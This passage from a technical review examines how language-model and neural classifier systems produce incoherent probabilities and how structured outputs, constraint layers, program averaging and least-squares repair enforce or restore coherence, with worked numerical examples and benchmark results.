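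The models could judge more than their direct answers showed. When GPT-4 saw both conditions together and simply chose the stronger one, it scored 0.54. BIRD also kept most of its advantage, scoring 0.57, when it gave each factor value a probability of 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on which outcome the value supported. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from breaking the question into factors, and less from estimating each factor's weight precisely.

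BIRD did less to improve the final choice between outcomes. With Llama 3.1, it scored 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points higher than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on three sets of questions. With Llama 2, it scored 2.4 points higher on one set and 2.8 and 4.8 points lower on the other two. These figures exclude cases where BIRD returned "unknown" because none of its factors matched the description.

Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tried to reduce the number of unknowns by generating many more factors. A longer list is more likely to contain factors that overlap, which leads to double counting. Suppose "on a busy road" and "heavy traffic nearby" would each give a location an 80% chance of being suitable. A network that treats them as independent evidence, starting from even odds, combines them as

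**0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94.**

If both phrases describe the same fact, the answer should have stayed at 0.80. ANCHOR therefore builds a second network that groups related factors under a shared hidden cause, then averages the two networks' answers. Qiu and colleagues report far fewer unknowns and more reliable probabilities than from asking language models directly.

### Errors in translation

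If a system writes a new program for each question, it can contradict itself as badly as a language model that answers directly. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) gave a language model a record of 22 days, eight of them rainy, and asked for programs to predict whether it would rain the next day. The model wrote 1,024 programs, and 960 of them ran. Many treated the days as independent and gave a probability near 0.364, the share of rainy days. Others assumed each day tends to resemble the one before. It had rained on the last three days, so these programs gave a probability near 0.667, the share of days with the same weather as the day before.

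If the system wrote the second kind of program when asked about rain and the first kind when asked about dry weather, it would report a 67% chance of rain and a 64% chance of no rain. The arbitrage profit would be 0.15 per unit staked, more than 70 times GPT-OSS-120B's average in the stock-return test. Each program is coherent on its own, and the contradiction arises when the system translates the questions into code.

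A program can also misstate the description it is meant to encode. Wong and colleagues read their system's code and found programs that did not average the rowers' speeds, although the description called for it. Others ignored the fact that a shoulder injury should weaken an athlete only in later matches. The language model could rearrange concepts from the examples in its prompt but struggled to invent new ones. It handled the order of events only after the researchers supplied code for it.

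Missing variables are easy to overlook because the program still returns a precise probability. For example, a program that leaves out injuries gives a forecast even for an injured athlete. BIRD, by contrast, returns "unknown" when no factor matches.

The numbers in a program may have little basis. If the language model had given careless sources a 0.5 chance of a true report instead of 0.2, the two answers in the example would have been 0.74 and 0.73 instead of 0.62 and 0.87, and both pairs are coherent. BIRD uses hand-picked conversions of "likely" to 80% and "very likely" to 100%, and it assumes that all values of an unmentioned factor are equally probable. Readers of the code can at least see and challenge such numbers, though the numbers may differ from the language model's own credences.

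Xu and colleagues measured how often programs make unsuitable statistical assumptions. Each of the nine models wrote 45 programs from short descriptions of data from a known process. The researchers compared each program's predictions for new data with those of a correct program. Among the programs that ran, the share that were wrong was 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.1 and 47% for GPT-4o-mini.

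Many of these programs used the wrong kind of distribution. The Poisson distribution, for example, is a standard choice for counts such as daily accidents, but it requires the variance to equal the mean. If the real counts vary more than that, the program's forecasts are too confident. Ordinary software tests caught none of the errors, because the programs ran and returned numbers in the right format.

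Checks of internal consistency can't find these errors either. Xu and colleagues planted errors in 200 cases and tried several ways to detect them. One check simulated data from the program and tested whether the engine could recover the settings behind the data. It flagged faulty and correct programs at the same rate, 5%. Checks that compared the program with real data caught 62% of the errors, or 78% when the researchers also fitted a small library of standard models for comparison.

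Language models can correct many of their own faulty programs when given a description of how the predictions failed to match the data. For 98 faulty programs by the more capable models, this feedback led to a successful repair in 84% of cases, compared with 71% for a review by another language model and 46% for a simple request for a corrected version. When the feedback was that the program had passed its software tests, the rate was 36%.

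Even a comparison with data doesn't reveal some structural errors. The example program first determines whether the source is careful and then whether its report is true. Another program could first determine whether the report is true, with probability 0.62, and then whether the source is careful, with probability 0.87 for true reports and 0.16 for false ones. Apart from rounding, the two programs give the same joint distribution and fit any record of past reports equally well. But if an editor makes sure the source is careful, the first program predicts a true report with probability 0.90. The second still predicts 0.62, because in that program carefulness has no effect on truth.

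### Averaging several programs

Since one program may be wrong, a designer can have the language model write many and average their answers. To keep the average coherent, the designer has to treat the choice of program as one more uncertain event. Suppose the language model is equally likely to write the example program or a second one in which the source is careful with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6:

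| | First program | Second program | Simple average | Coherent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report true | 0.620 | 0.410 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Source careful and report true | 0.540 | 0.270 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Source careful, given report true | 0.871 | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.786 |

The simple average works for the first two rows but fails for the conditional probability in the third, which must equal 0.405/0.515 = 0.786. The first program gave a higher probability that the report is true, so it should get more weight once we learn that the report is true. Weighting the programs 0.62 to 0.41 gives 0.786. ANCHOR averages conditional probabilities from its two networks, so its answers could become incoherent in the same way unless the weights change with the evidence.

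Domke's method uses this rule for any number of programs. The language model writes N programs, m₁ to m_N, and the final answer is

**P(answer | data) = Σₙ wₙ P(answer | data, mₙ), with wₙ proportional to P(data | mₙ).**

The sum counts a program each time the language model writes it, so how often the model writes a program acts as that program's prior probability. In the rain example, a simple average of all the programs gave 0.573. The weighted average gave 0.793, because one program that linked the weather over several days outweighed all the others.

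Weighting had mixed results on Domke's other problems. It clearly improved on a simple average for estimating, from 150 measurements, how the density of gold varied along a rod. It had no obvious benefit for tracking a candidate's popularity or predicting city temperatures. The gold problem also needed many attempts, since only 71 of 16,384 programs worked with the measurements.

The weights have to come from data, which many questions lack. A one-off question, such as whether a particular factory will close, may have few observations to favour one program over another. The average then depends mostly on which programs the language model tends to write. Agreement among the programs is only weak evidence that their answer is accurate, because Wong and colleagues found that their system's programs were too similar.

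With plenty of data, one program often gets nearly all the weight in the average. If a program gives each of 20 independent observations 1.5 times the probability that a rival gives it, its weight relative to the rival's grows by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. That is reasonable if one of the programs is correct, but if all of them are wrong, the best one can still get nearly all the weight.

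Bhide, Gupta and colleagues observed this collapse in forecasts of losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires (*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, 2026). They generated 250 programs for each hazard, kept those that worked and fitted them to data from 20 US counties. Domke's rule put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program each time. They compared it with *stacking*, which chooses weights so that the combined programs best predict each observation from the others. Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs, but its predictions for ten new counties were almost exactly as good as those from Domke's rule.

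Stacking therefore captured more of the uncertainty about which program to use, but it didn't make the forecasts more accurate. It also gives up part of the coherence guarantee. Its weights are not probabilities that the programs are correct, so new evidence doesn't change them by Bayes' rule, and forecasts made before and after that evidence may not fit a single joint distribution.

Even the weights in Domke's rule are hard to calculate. The probability that a program assigns to the data usually has no simple formula, so Domke's system estimates a lower bound on it. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, showed that this bound depends on how the language model writes the program. In a standard problem with eight schools, a program can draw each school's test-score effect directly from a bell curve, or draw a standard bell-curve value and then shift and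 scale it. The two versions describe the same distribution and should get the same weight, but Domke's procedure gave one 1.9 times the weight of the other. In a larger problem with 64 groups, the ratio was 8.9.

Language models differ widely in which version they write. Xu classified 360 programs from six models and found that GPT-4o-mini always drew the effects directly, while Claude Opus 5 never did. GPT-5.5 drew them directly about half the time, so two runs on the same question could weight the same hypothesis differently. Xu didn't run these programs through the full averaging procedure, so it is unclear how often the final answer would change much.

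Xu also tested a repair that rewrites each program in equivalent forms and keeps the highest lower bound. In the eight-schools problem, this nearly closed the gap between the estimated and true values. The repair works only for types of rewriting a designer supplied in advance. It corrects the weights but not any assumptions that all the programs share.

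## What do structured outputs and constraint layers guarantee?

Structured outputs and constraint layers can guarantee exact coherence, but only among answers that the system computes together. Answers to questions asked separately can still contradict each other.

### Softmax

The *softmax* function turns a neural network's scores for a set of options into probabilities:

**pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),**

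where sₖ is the score of option k. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the total one. The result is a joint distribution in which each option is a world.

Softmax builds in the assumption that exactly one option is right. If a customer's message fits none of the listed requests, those requests still share all the probability. Unless the designer adds a "none of these" option, the probabilities only compare the listed options with each other.

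The order of the options can also change the answer. Joy reordered the options for Jev and for Laya, an open decision model with about 421 million parameters. Laya's top choice changed in 62% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and Jev's in 6% to 20%. Each set of probabilities still summed to one, apart from rounding.

### Gaps between separate questions

Jev and Laya are *typed decision models*, built to return probabilities over named options. Audits have found large gaps between their answers to separate questions. Li and colleagues tested Jev on 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which was correct. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. They also asked once which of the three applied. Joy compared Jev's probabilities for broad categories with the sums of its probabilities for the specific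 labels inside them.

| Check on Jev | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Three labels in one multiple-choice question: sum compared with 1 | 0 |
| A statement and its negation: sum compared with 1 | 0.064 |
| The same label in a yes/no question and in a multiple-choice question | 0.091 |
| "X or Y" compared with the sum of X and Y | 0.138 |
| Three labels in separate yes/no questions: sum compared with 1 | 0.141 |
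| Broad categories compared with the totals of their specific labels | 0.219 to 0.349 |

The last row gives the total variation, the amount of probability that would have to move between categories to make the two answers equal.

Much of the incoherence in Li and colleagues' test came from Jev's tendency to give probabilities that were too high. Exactly one of three labels was true, so coherent yes/no answers had to average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.380. That excess of 0.047 is counted once in a statement-and-negation pair and three times in the sum over three labels. The three probabilities summed to more than one on 159 of the 160 items.

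Rescaling the yes/no answers to sum to one did not reconcile them with the multiple-choice answers. The average gap between the two for the same label was 0.091 before rescaling and 0.096 after. Part of the incoherence may come from sensitivity to wording, since Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, even though the two mean the same thing in this test.

Jev's developer, TypeSafe, acknowledged such gaps. Kato reports that the documentation included an example in which the probabilities for a question and its negation summed to 1.19. In another example, a question received 0.22 when it asked for a single probability and 0.01 when it offered a choice between yes and no. The documentation advised users not to expect separate answers to obey arithmetic rules. TypeSafe later removed the examples.

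### Deriving every answer from the worlds

A designer can avoid these contradictions by asking the model only for the probabilities of worlds and calculating everything else. In the stock-return test, the four bins are the worlds. Suppose a model gives them 0.15, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.11, from the lowest returns to the highest. The probability of a negative return is then 0.15 + 0.38 = 0.53, and the probability of a return between −1 and 1 is 0.38 + 0.36 = 0.74. The same four numbers determine the probabilities of the other events in the test, as well as conditional probabilities. For example, the probability that a return is above −1, given that it is negative, is 0.38/0.53 = 0.72.

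If the model's four numbers do not sum to one, ordinary code can divide them by their total. A system that stores the four results can answer any question about the bins coherently, even in separate sessions. The drawback is that the list grows with each added stock, from four entries for one stock to 16 for two.

For long lists, a designer can build up the worlds in steps:

**P(specific label) = P(its category) × P(specific label, given the category).**

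These products also sum to one, so they form a coherent distribution. Joy tested its accuracy on 2,500 texts from three datasets: TREC (factual questions), CLINC150 and MASSIVE (both requests to a digital assistant). Each model chose among all the specific labels directly. It also chose among the broad categories, and then among the specific labels within each category. Joy multiplied each category's probability by the probability of each label within it, and took the label with the highest product.

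| Dataset | Jev, direct | Jev, in steps | Laya, direct | Laya, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 50 labels | 72.2% | 60.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| CLINC150, 150 labels | 91.0% | 68.1% | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| MASSIVE, 60 labels | 83.3% | 66.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

All these methods produce coherent distributions over the labels, but their accuracy differs by up to 23 percentage points for the same model. Choosing a category first and then a label lowered Jev's accuracy because it often picked the wrong category. For the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00 when it chose directly. CLINC150 puts that label under banking, but Jev gave the highest probability to the utility category and zero to banking. Multiplying the category and label probabilities therefore gave "pay bill" zero, and the top label became "calculator".

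So a broad question is not always easier than a specific one. On CLINC150, Jev chose the right category only 68.3% of the time when asked for it directly, but the category of its top specific label would have been right at least 91.0% of the time. Laya showed the opposite pattern on TREC, where it chose the right category 89.2% of the time but the right specific label only 28.8%. A designer therefore needs labelled examples to decide which probabilities to ask for and which to calculate.

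Joy's comparison doesn't show why the steps helped Laya, because the steps changed the wording, the number of options and their order all at once, and Laya's software adjusts its confidence according to the number of options. Higher accuracy also didn't always bring better calibration. On MASSIVE, the average gap between Laya's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.046 to 0.124.

### JSON schemas and grouped questions

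Developers often ask language models to answer in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. A *schema* specifies which fields an answer must have and what kind of value goes in each. For example, it can require the fields "rain" and "dry", each holding a number between 0 and 1. An answer of 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for dry satisfies this schema, because the standard schema language has no way to constrain the sum of two fields.

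Output that fits a schema can still contain incoherent probabilities. In their stock-return experiments, Andrews and Sarkar accepted an answer only if it was valid JSON with exactly the requested fields and probabilities between 0 and 1. All the incoherence they measured was in answers that passed this check. A better schema would ask only for the probabilities of the worlds and leave the remaining arithmetic to code.

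Putting related questions into one query can help even without such a schema. Andrews and Sarkar nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by listing all 14 events together. The remaining arbitrage profit was about what rounding alone would produce.

The benefit depended on which questions appeared together. Pairing each event with its complement significantly lowered the profit, while pairing more loosely connected events, such as two partly overlapping ranges, significantly raised it. This is plausibly because the model adjusts its answers to fit each other when the relation between them is easy to see.

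A model is not guaranteed to make this adjustment. Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten of their questions about an item in one request, and its average negation error stayed at 0.064. Grouping the questions changed its answers no more than repeating an identical request did. Jev may process each question independently, although its design is not public. The result for GPT-OSS-120B comes from a single set of 14 questions, so a system that relies on grouping should still check the answers.

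### Constrained decoding

A developer can enforce a schema or a list of labels with *constrained decoding*. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the software removes every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. The answer always has the right form, but the rescaling can distort the relative probabilities of the valid answers.

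Suppose a support system allows two labels, "payment failed" and "refund requested". Without constraints, the model starts with "payment" 60% of the time and "refund" 40% of the time. After "payment", it usually continues with "received", which isn't on the list, and continues with "failed" only 10% of the time. After "refund", it continues with "requested" 90% of the time.

| | Payment failed | Refund requested |
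|---|---|---|
| Probability in free writing | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Share among valid answers | 14% | 86% |
| Probability under constrained decoding | 60% | 40% |

Both first words are allowed, so the software leaves their probabilities at 60% and 40%. After "payment", the only valid continuation is "failed", so "payment failed" becomes the more likely label even though the model originally gave it the lower probability. The software could prevent this by weighting each first word by the chance that it leads to a valid answer, but that requires looking ahead through the possible continuations.

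This problem doesn't arise when the answer is a single token, but rescaling can still mislead if the model gave much of the probability to other answers. Li and colleagues' next-word test of Qwen3.8-27B counted only "yes" and "no", which together usually had nearly all the probability (median 0.968). Excluding cases where their total was below 0.8 barely changed the average negation error (0.292 instead of 0.293). On "X or Y" questions, where low totals were more common, it reduced the error from 0.343 to 0.278. Rescaling therefore explains little of Qwen's incoherence on negation, though it may explain some on "X or Y" questions.

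Format rules can also interfere with reasoning. If the first field must contain the answer, a model without a separate reasoning stage has to answer before working through the problem. Putting a reasoning field first avoids this, as does using a model that reasons before it starts the structured output.

The evidence on how much format matters is mixed. GPT-OSS-120B had to answer every stock-return query in strict JSON, and it was still the most coherent of the 15 models. It ran with its default reasoning settings, so it could reason before answering. Even without reasoning, Qwen was more coherent when it wrote its probabilities in JSON than in its next-word probabilities, but the written probabilities were crude. Its 960 answers took only eight values, and 70% were either 0.05 or 0.95.

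Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a decision model followed an option's name instead of its definition. These tests are evidence that strict formats can coexist with coherent answers and that the choice of format can change a probability. None of them compared one model's reasoning with and without a format rule, so they don't measure whether, or how much, such rules impair reasoning.

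### The maximum rule for class hierarchies

Many classifiers can apply several labels at once and compute a separate probability for each. A neural network that does this might give a picture a probability of 0.6 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", although every cat is an animal. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) introduced a constraint layer that prevents this. The layer sets the probability of each class to the highest value that the network gave to the class itself or any of its subclasses. In this example, "animal" rises to 0.6 and the other two stay the same.

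A parent class can then never be less probable than its child, so software that applies the same threshold to both can't accept "cat" and reject "animal". The probabilities are also fully coherent if the hierarchy is the only declared relation. We can show this by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 and counting each label as true if its probability is above that number. Each label is then true with its assigned probability, and "animal" is true whenever "cat" is.

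The maximum rule doesn't cover other relations, such as mutual exclusion. If the picture shows at most one animal, "cat" and "dog" exclude each other, so "animal" must have a probability of at least 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The layer's answer of 0.6 allows an arbitrage profit of 0.067 per unit staked.

The layer also needs a special training method. Suppose the network sees a picture of a horse and gives "cat" 0.3 and "animal" 0.1. The layer raises "animal" to 0.3 by copying the probability of "cat". Ordinary training then increases "animal" by increasing "cat", even though the picture shows a horse. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the training objective to train a parent class only through subclasses that apply. In a synthetic test with nine nested classes, this raised the average score from 0.938 to 0.974 on a measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 1.

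On 20 real datasets, most of them about gene functions, their network scored higher than four earlier methods on 17. *GHiML* (2026), a paper on seabed images, describes the approach as the predominant framework for classification with such hierarchies.

### Semantic probabilistic layers

A *semantic probabilistic layer* can enforce any rule that a designer can write as a logical formula over the labels. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, defined it as

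**p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) · c(x, y).**

Here x is the input, such as a picture, and y is one complete combination of labels. The network assigns a probability q to each combination. The factor c is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities sum to one.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the layer with two rules, that a cat is an animal and that a dog is an animal. Take the same network outputs as before (0.6 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal") and suppose that the network treats the labels as independent. The probability of a cat, no dog and an animal is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. The full calculation is:

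| Combination | Network | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| No cat, no dog, no animal | 0.16 | 0.242 |
| No cat, no dog, some other animal | 0.16 | 0.242 |
| Cat, no dog, animal | 0.24 | 0.364 |
| Dog, no cat, animal | 0.04 | 0.061 |
| Cat, dog, animal | 0.06 | 0.091 |
| A cat or dog (or both) but no animal | 0.34 | 0 |

The allowed combinations have a total probability of Z = 0.66, so the layer divides each one's probability by 0.66. Adding up the rows for each label gives 0.45 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.76 for "animal". The maximum rule gave 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6 for the same picture. Both sets are coherent under the two rules, but that doesn't show which is more accurate.

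The semantic probabilistic layer produces a full joint distribution, which can be used to calculate conditional probabilities. The probability of a cat given an animal is 0.45/0.76 ≈ 0.60. If a designer adds the rule that "cat" and "dog" exclude each other, the layer removes the row with both and divides the remaining rows by their total, 0.60. The probabilities become 0.40 for "cat", 0.07 for "dog" and 0.73 for "animal", which satisfy all three rules.

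Listing every combination becomes impossible when there are many labels, so the layer uses a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications that handles many combinations at once. In the example, the circuit can split on whether there is an animal. If there is, "cat" and "dog" are unrestricted, so this branch contributes 0.5. If there isn't, both must be false, so this branch contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. The two branches add up to 0.66, the same as the five allowed rows. With 20 kinds of animal, two branches would still be enough to cover more than a million allowed combinations.

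Rules with more complicated connections need much larger circuits. Someone also has to supply the rules, and *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) notes that the layer needs them as a well-formed logical formula. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond* (2026) takes the rules from ontologies, which formally describe how concepts relate, and converts the rules into circuits.

### Accuracy with and without the layer

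Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on three tasks in which most combinations of labels are invalid. In the first, a network had to find the shortest path through a small grid. In the second, it had to predict a person's ranking of four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. In the third, it had to find the easiest route across a 12 × 12 map from the game *Warcraft II*.

| Task | Exactly right, no layer | Exactly right, with layer | Obeys the rules, no layer | Obeys the rules, with layer |
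|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 5.6% | 37.6% | 7.0% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | 1.0% | 20.8% | 2.7% | 100% |
| Map routes | 55.0% | 78.2% | 56.9% | 100% |

The gains are large because the unconstrained networks often produced outputs that weren't valid paths or rankings. Accuracy on single labels didn't always improve. On the maps, the share of squares labelled correctly fell from 97.7% to 96.3%. This can happen because an unbroken path that takes a different route from the right answer gets many squares wrong, while a broken path can still get nearly all of them right.

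In tests on class hierarchies, the layer also got all of an item's labels right more often than the maximum rule did on 11 of 12 datasets. In one set of medical images, it did so for 86.1% of items, compared with 79.8% for the maximum rule. Its accuracy on single labels was slightly lower on 11 of the 12. The tests scored only the most probable answer and did not measure Brier scores, so they are weak evidence about whether the layer's probabilities are accurate.

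### Newer layers

Exact layers become too slow on some larger problems, and newer ones gain speed by guaranteeing less. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that goes through the variables one at a time. If the network's top choice for a variable would break the rules given the earlier choices, the layer raises the probability of the best permitted option until it just exceeds all the others.

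On 12 × 12 maps, adding the CASPER layer increased the share of valid routes from 62.5% to 100% and the share of optimal routes from 59.7% to 78.7%. On 30 × 30 maps, the exact layers in the comparison exceeded the time limit. CASPER still increased the share of valid routes from 6.4% to 100%, but the share of optimal routes rose only from 5.1% to 12.1%.

CASPER guarantees that the top choices obey the rules, but its probabilities can remain badly incoherent. In Konathala and colleagues' example, a shape must always be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. With a margin of 0.01, CASPER changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. This makes yellow the top choice but leaves the forbidden colours with a total probability of 0.595. An arbitrageur could pay 0.405 for a bet that pays 1 if the shape is yellow, and be certain of a profit of 0.595.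 A semantic probabilistic layer would give yellow a probability of 1.

Constraint layers don't always make predictions more accurate. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) tested CCN+, which extends the maximum rule to more general constraints, on artificial tasks with yes/no labels. Compared with a network without the layer, CCN+ raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point with two constraints per label and lowered it by 1.6 points with four. Both changes were close to the margin of error. The layer became less useful with more training data, and with 16,000 examples it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

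The effect may be small partly because these networks' outputs already satisfied the rules most of the time. With two rules per label, the network without a constraint layer broke them in 10.5% of cases, far less often than the networks that drew routes on maps. Also, replacing a forbidden answer with a permitted one doesn't guarantee that the new answer is correct.

Buleshnyi and colleagues got higher accuracy from a network that had no access to the rules. It predicted the labels one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, and learned from the examples which combinations occur. With two rules per label, it was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network and broke the rules in 1.1% of cases.

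## How are incoherent probabilities repaired, and does repair help?

The standard repair method lowers the total squared error of a group of answers whichever outcomes occur, as long as the declared relations are true. The gain is small unless the answers were badly incoherent, and individual answers can get worse.

### The procedure

A designer lists the questions, states how they are related and collects the model's answers. Software then replaces them with the nearest coherent answers and measures the distance between the two. This distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and replacing the answers on that basis is called *least-squares projection*. In the rest of this section, "residual" means the distance measured this way.

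When statements are related in simple ways, the software can repair their probabilities with basic arithmetic. If a statement gets 0.9 and its negation gets 0.3, the sum is 0.2 too high, so the software lowers each answer by 0.1, to 0.8 and 0.2. If A implies B but A has the higher probability, it sets both to their average. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, it subtracts an equal share of the excess from each answer. If an answer would fall below zero, the software sets it to zero and subtracts the rest of the excess equally from the others. For example, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.75 become 0, 0.525 and 0.475.

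Conjunctions are harder to repair because several limits can apply at once. The probability of "A and B" can't exceed that of A or of B, and it must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. Software can enforce one limit at a time and cycle through them until the probabilities settle. The results are coherent but may not be the coherent probabilities closest to the originals. A refinement called Dykstra's algorithm finds the closest ones.

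Researchers developed these methods for human forecasts. In 2006, *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* described a way to combine many contradictory forecasts. The algorithm averages the forecasts of each event, then repairs small groups of related events in turn. Each step improves the Brier score regardless of which events occur. Working in small groups avoids listing every possible combination of outcomes, but the final forecasts may still contain contradictions that don't appear within any one group.

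### A four-way example

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four language models about the largest stock-market debut by a US AI startup in 2026. Each model got a yes/no question about whether the company would fall into a different one of four categories (infrastructure, model labs, applications or other). Their probabilities were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which sum to 2.50 instead of 1. This was the most incoherent of 100 such groups.

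The excess is 1.50, so least-squares projection subtracts 0.375 from each answer. Proportional scaling, a common alternative, divides each answer by 2.5. The last three columns give the total squared error over all four questions if the sector in that row wins.

| Stated | Least squares | Scaling | Error, stated | Error, least squares | Error, scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.156 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
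| 0.73 | 0.355 | 0.292 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 0.67 | 0.295 | 0.268 | 1.30 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.71 | 0.335 | 0.284 | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Least squares lowers the error by 0.56 whichever sector wins. Scaling also lowers it in all four cases, by more than least squares in two and by less in the other two, so which repair is better depends on the outcome.

But proportional scaling doesn't always help. It turns 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.75 and 0.25. If the first statement is true, this raises the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.125, whereas least squares gives 0.8 and 0.2 and lowers the error to 0.08.

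### Why least-squares projection always lowers the total error

Let p be the list of stated answers, q the nearest coherent list, and w the actual outcome, written as a list of ones and zeros. The coherent set is convex and contains q and w, so it contains the line segment between them. No point on that segment is closer to p than q is, because q is the nearest coherent point. The angle at q between the directions to p and w is therefore at least 90 degrees, which means that (p − q)·(w − q) ≤ 0, where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists question by question and adding the results.

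Writing p − w as (p − q) − (w − q) and squaring gives

**|p − w|² = |p − q|² + |q − w|² − 2(p − q)·(w − q) ≥ |p − q|² + |q − w|².**

The left side is the total squared error before repair, and |q − w|² is the error after it. Repair therefore lowers the error by at least |p − q|², the square of the residual, which can be calculated without knowing the outcome. In the four-way example, the residual is 0.75 and its square is 0.5625, the improvement shown in the table.

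The improvement can be larger than the guaranteed minimum. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a second event that the first implies. Least squares moves both to 0.75, which guarantees that the total squared error falls by at least 0.08. If the second event happens without the first, the error falls by 0.48, from 1.105 to 0.625.

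Predd and colleagues extended de Finetti's work on squared error to every continuous *proper scoring rule*, meaning a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. They proved that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better however events turn out, and that no forecast has this advantage over a coherent one. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer some coherent forecast to an incoherent one, but it doesn't help in choosing between two coherent forecasts.

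Repair guarantees only a tiny gain for models that are already nearly coherent. If the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation differs from one by g, repair moves each probability by g/2 and lowers the Brier score by g²/4. In Potash's tests, recent models typically had a gap of about 0.02, so repair lowers the score by 0.0001. The reduction is 0.001 for Jev's average gap of 0.064 and 0.0625 for a gap of 0.5.

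### Matching the repair to the score

Least-squares projection guarantees a lower squared error but not a better score under other rules. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that each proper scoring rule has its own measure of distance. Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities by a rule's own measure improves the score under that rule, whatever the outcome.

The logarithmic score, for example, is a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes get very large penalties. The matching repair for the four-way example multiplies the odds of each answer by the same factor, about 0.18, which gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.30.

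Suppose the sector that got 0.39 wins. The total logarithmic penalty over the four questions is 4.60 before repair. The matching repair lowers it to 3.34, but least squares raises it to 5.40 by cutting the winner's probability to 0.015. A designer whose system acts on very small probabilities, such as the chance of a rare accident, therefore has reason to avoid least squares.

### Individual answers, calibration and false relations

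Repair can make one answer less accurate while improving the group as a whole. In the four-way example, least squares cuts one answer from 0.39 to 0.015. If that sector wins, that answer's squared error rises from 0.37 to 0.97, even though the total squared error falls.

Kato shows that, without data on outcomes, no repair method can rule out making an individual answer worse. For any question that could go either way, the stated probability might have been exactly right, with all the error in the related answers. Any change to it would then raise its expected squared error by the average squared size of the change. So if only one answer in a group matters, coherence alone does not guarantee that repair will help.

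Repair can also worsen some measures of calibration. In Kato's example, a model always gives three exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, while their actual frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Least-squares repair changes the model's answers to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The total squared gap between answers and frequencies falls from 0.17 to 0.14, but the total absolute gap rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The repaired answers would pass every coherence check, so a designer who wants a record of the original contradiction has to save the residual.

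The guarantee no longer holds if a declared relation is false. In the earlier case, a designer wrongly declares that one of two parties must win. If a model gives each party 45% and leaves 10% for an outsider, the software raises both answers to 50%. If the outsider wins, their total squared error rises from 0.405 to 0.50. The proof fails here because the actual outcome lies outside the set the designer declared coherent.

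### Accuracy on questions with known outcomes

Kotawala tested repair on systems that send related questions to different models, using Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered groups of questions from Paleka and colleagues' benchmark and from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model gave eight probabilities per question, which Kotawala averaged.

Software first made each model's own answers to a group coherent. For each question, it then picked one of the four models at random and used that model's answer. Four random draws for each group gave 1,876 combined groups. Any remaining incoherence came from mixing the models' answers. Finally, the software repaired the combined answers. The Brier scores below cover the groups with known outcomes:

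| Relation | Still incoherent after mixing | Brier score, no repair | Each model's answers repaired | Combined answers also repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes | 94% | 0.2165 | 0.1864 | 0.1817 |
| Negation | 66% | 0.2367 | 0.2301 | 0.2165 |
| "A and B" | 33% | 0.2270 | 0.2186 | 0.2110 |
| "A or B" | 43% | 0.2538 | 0.2557 | 0.2584 |

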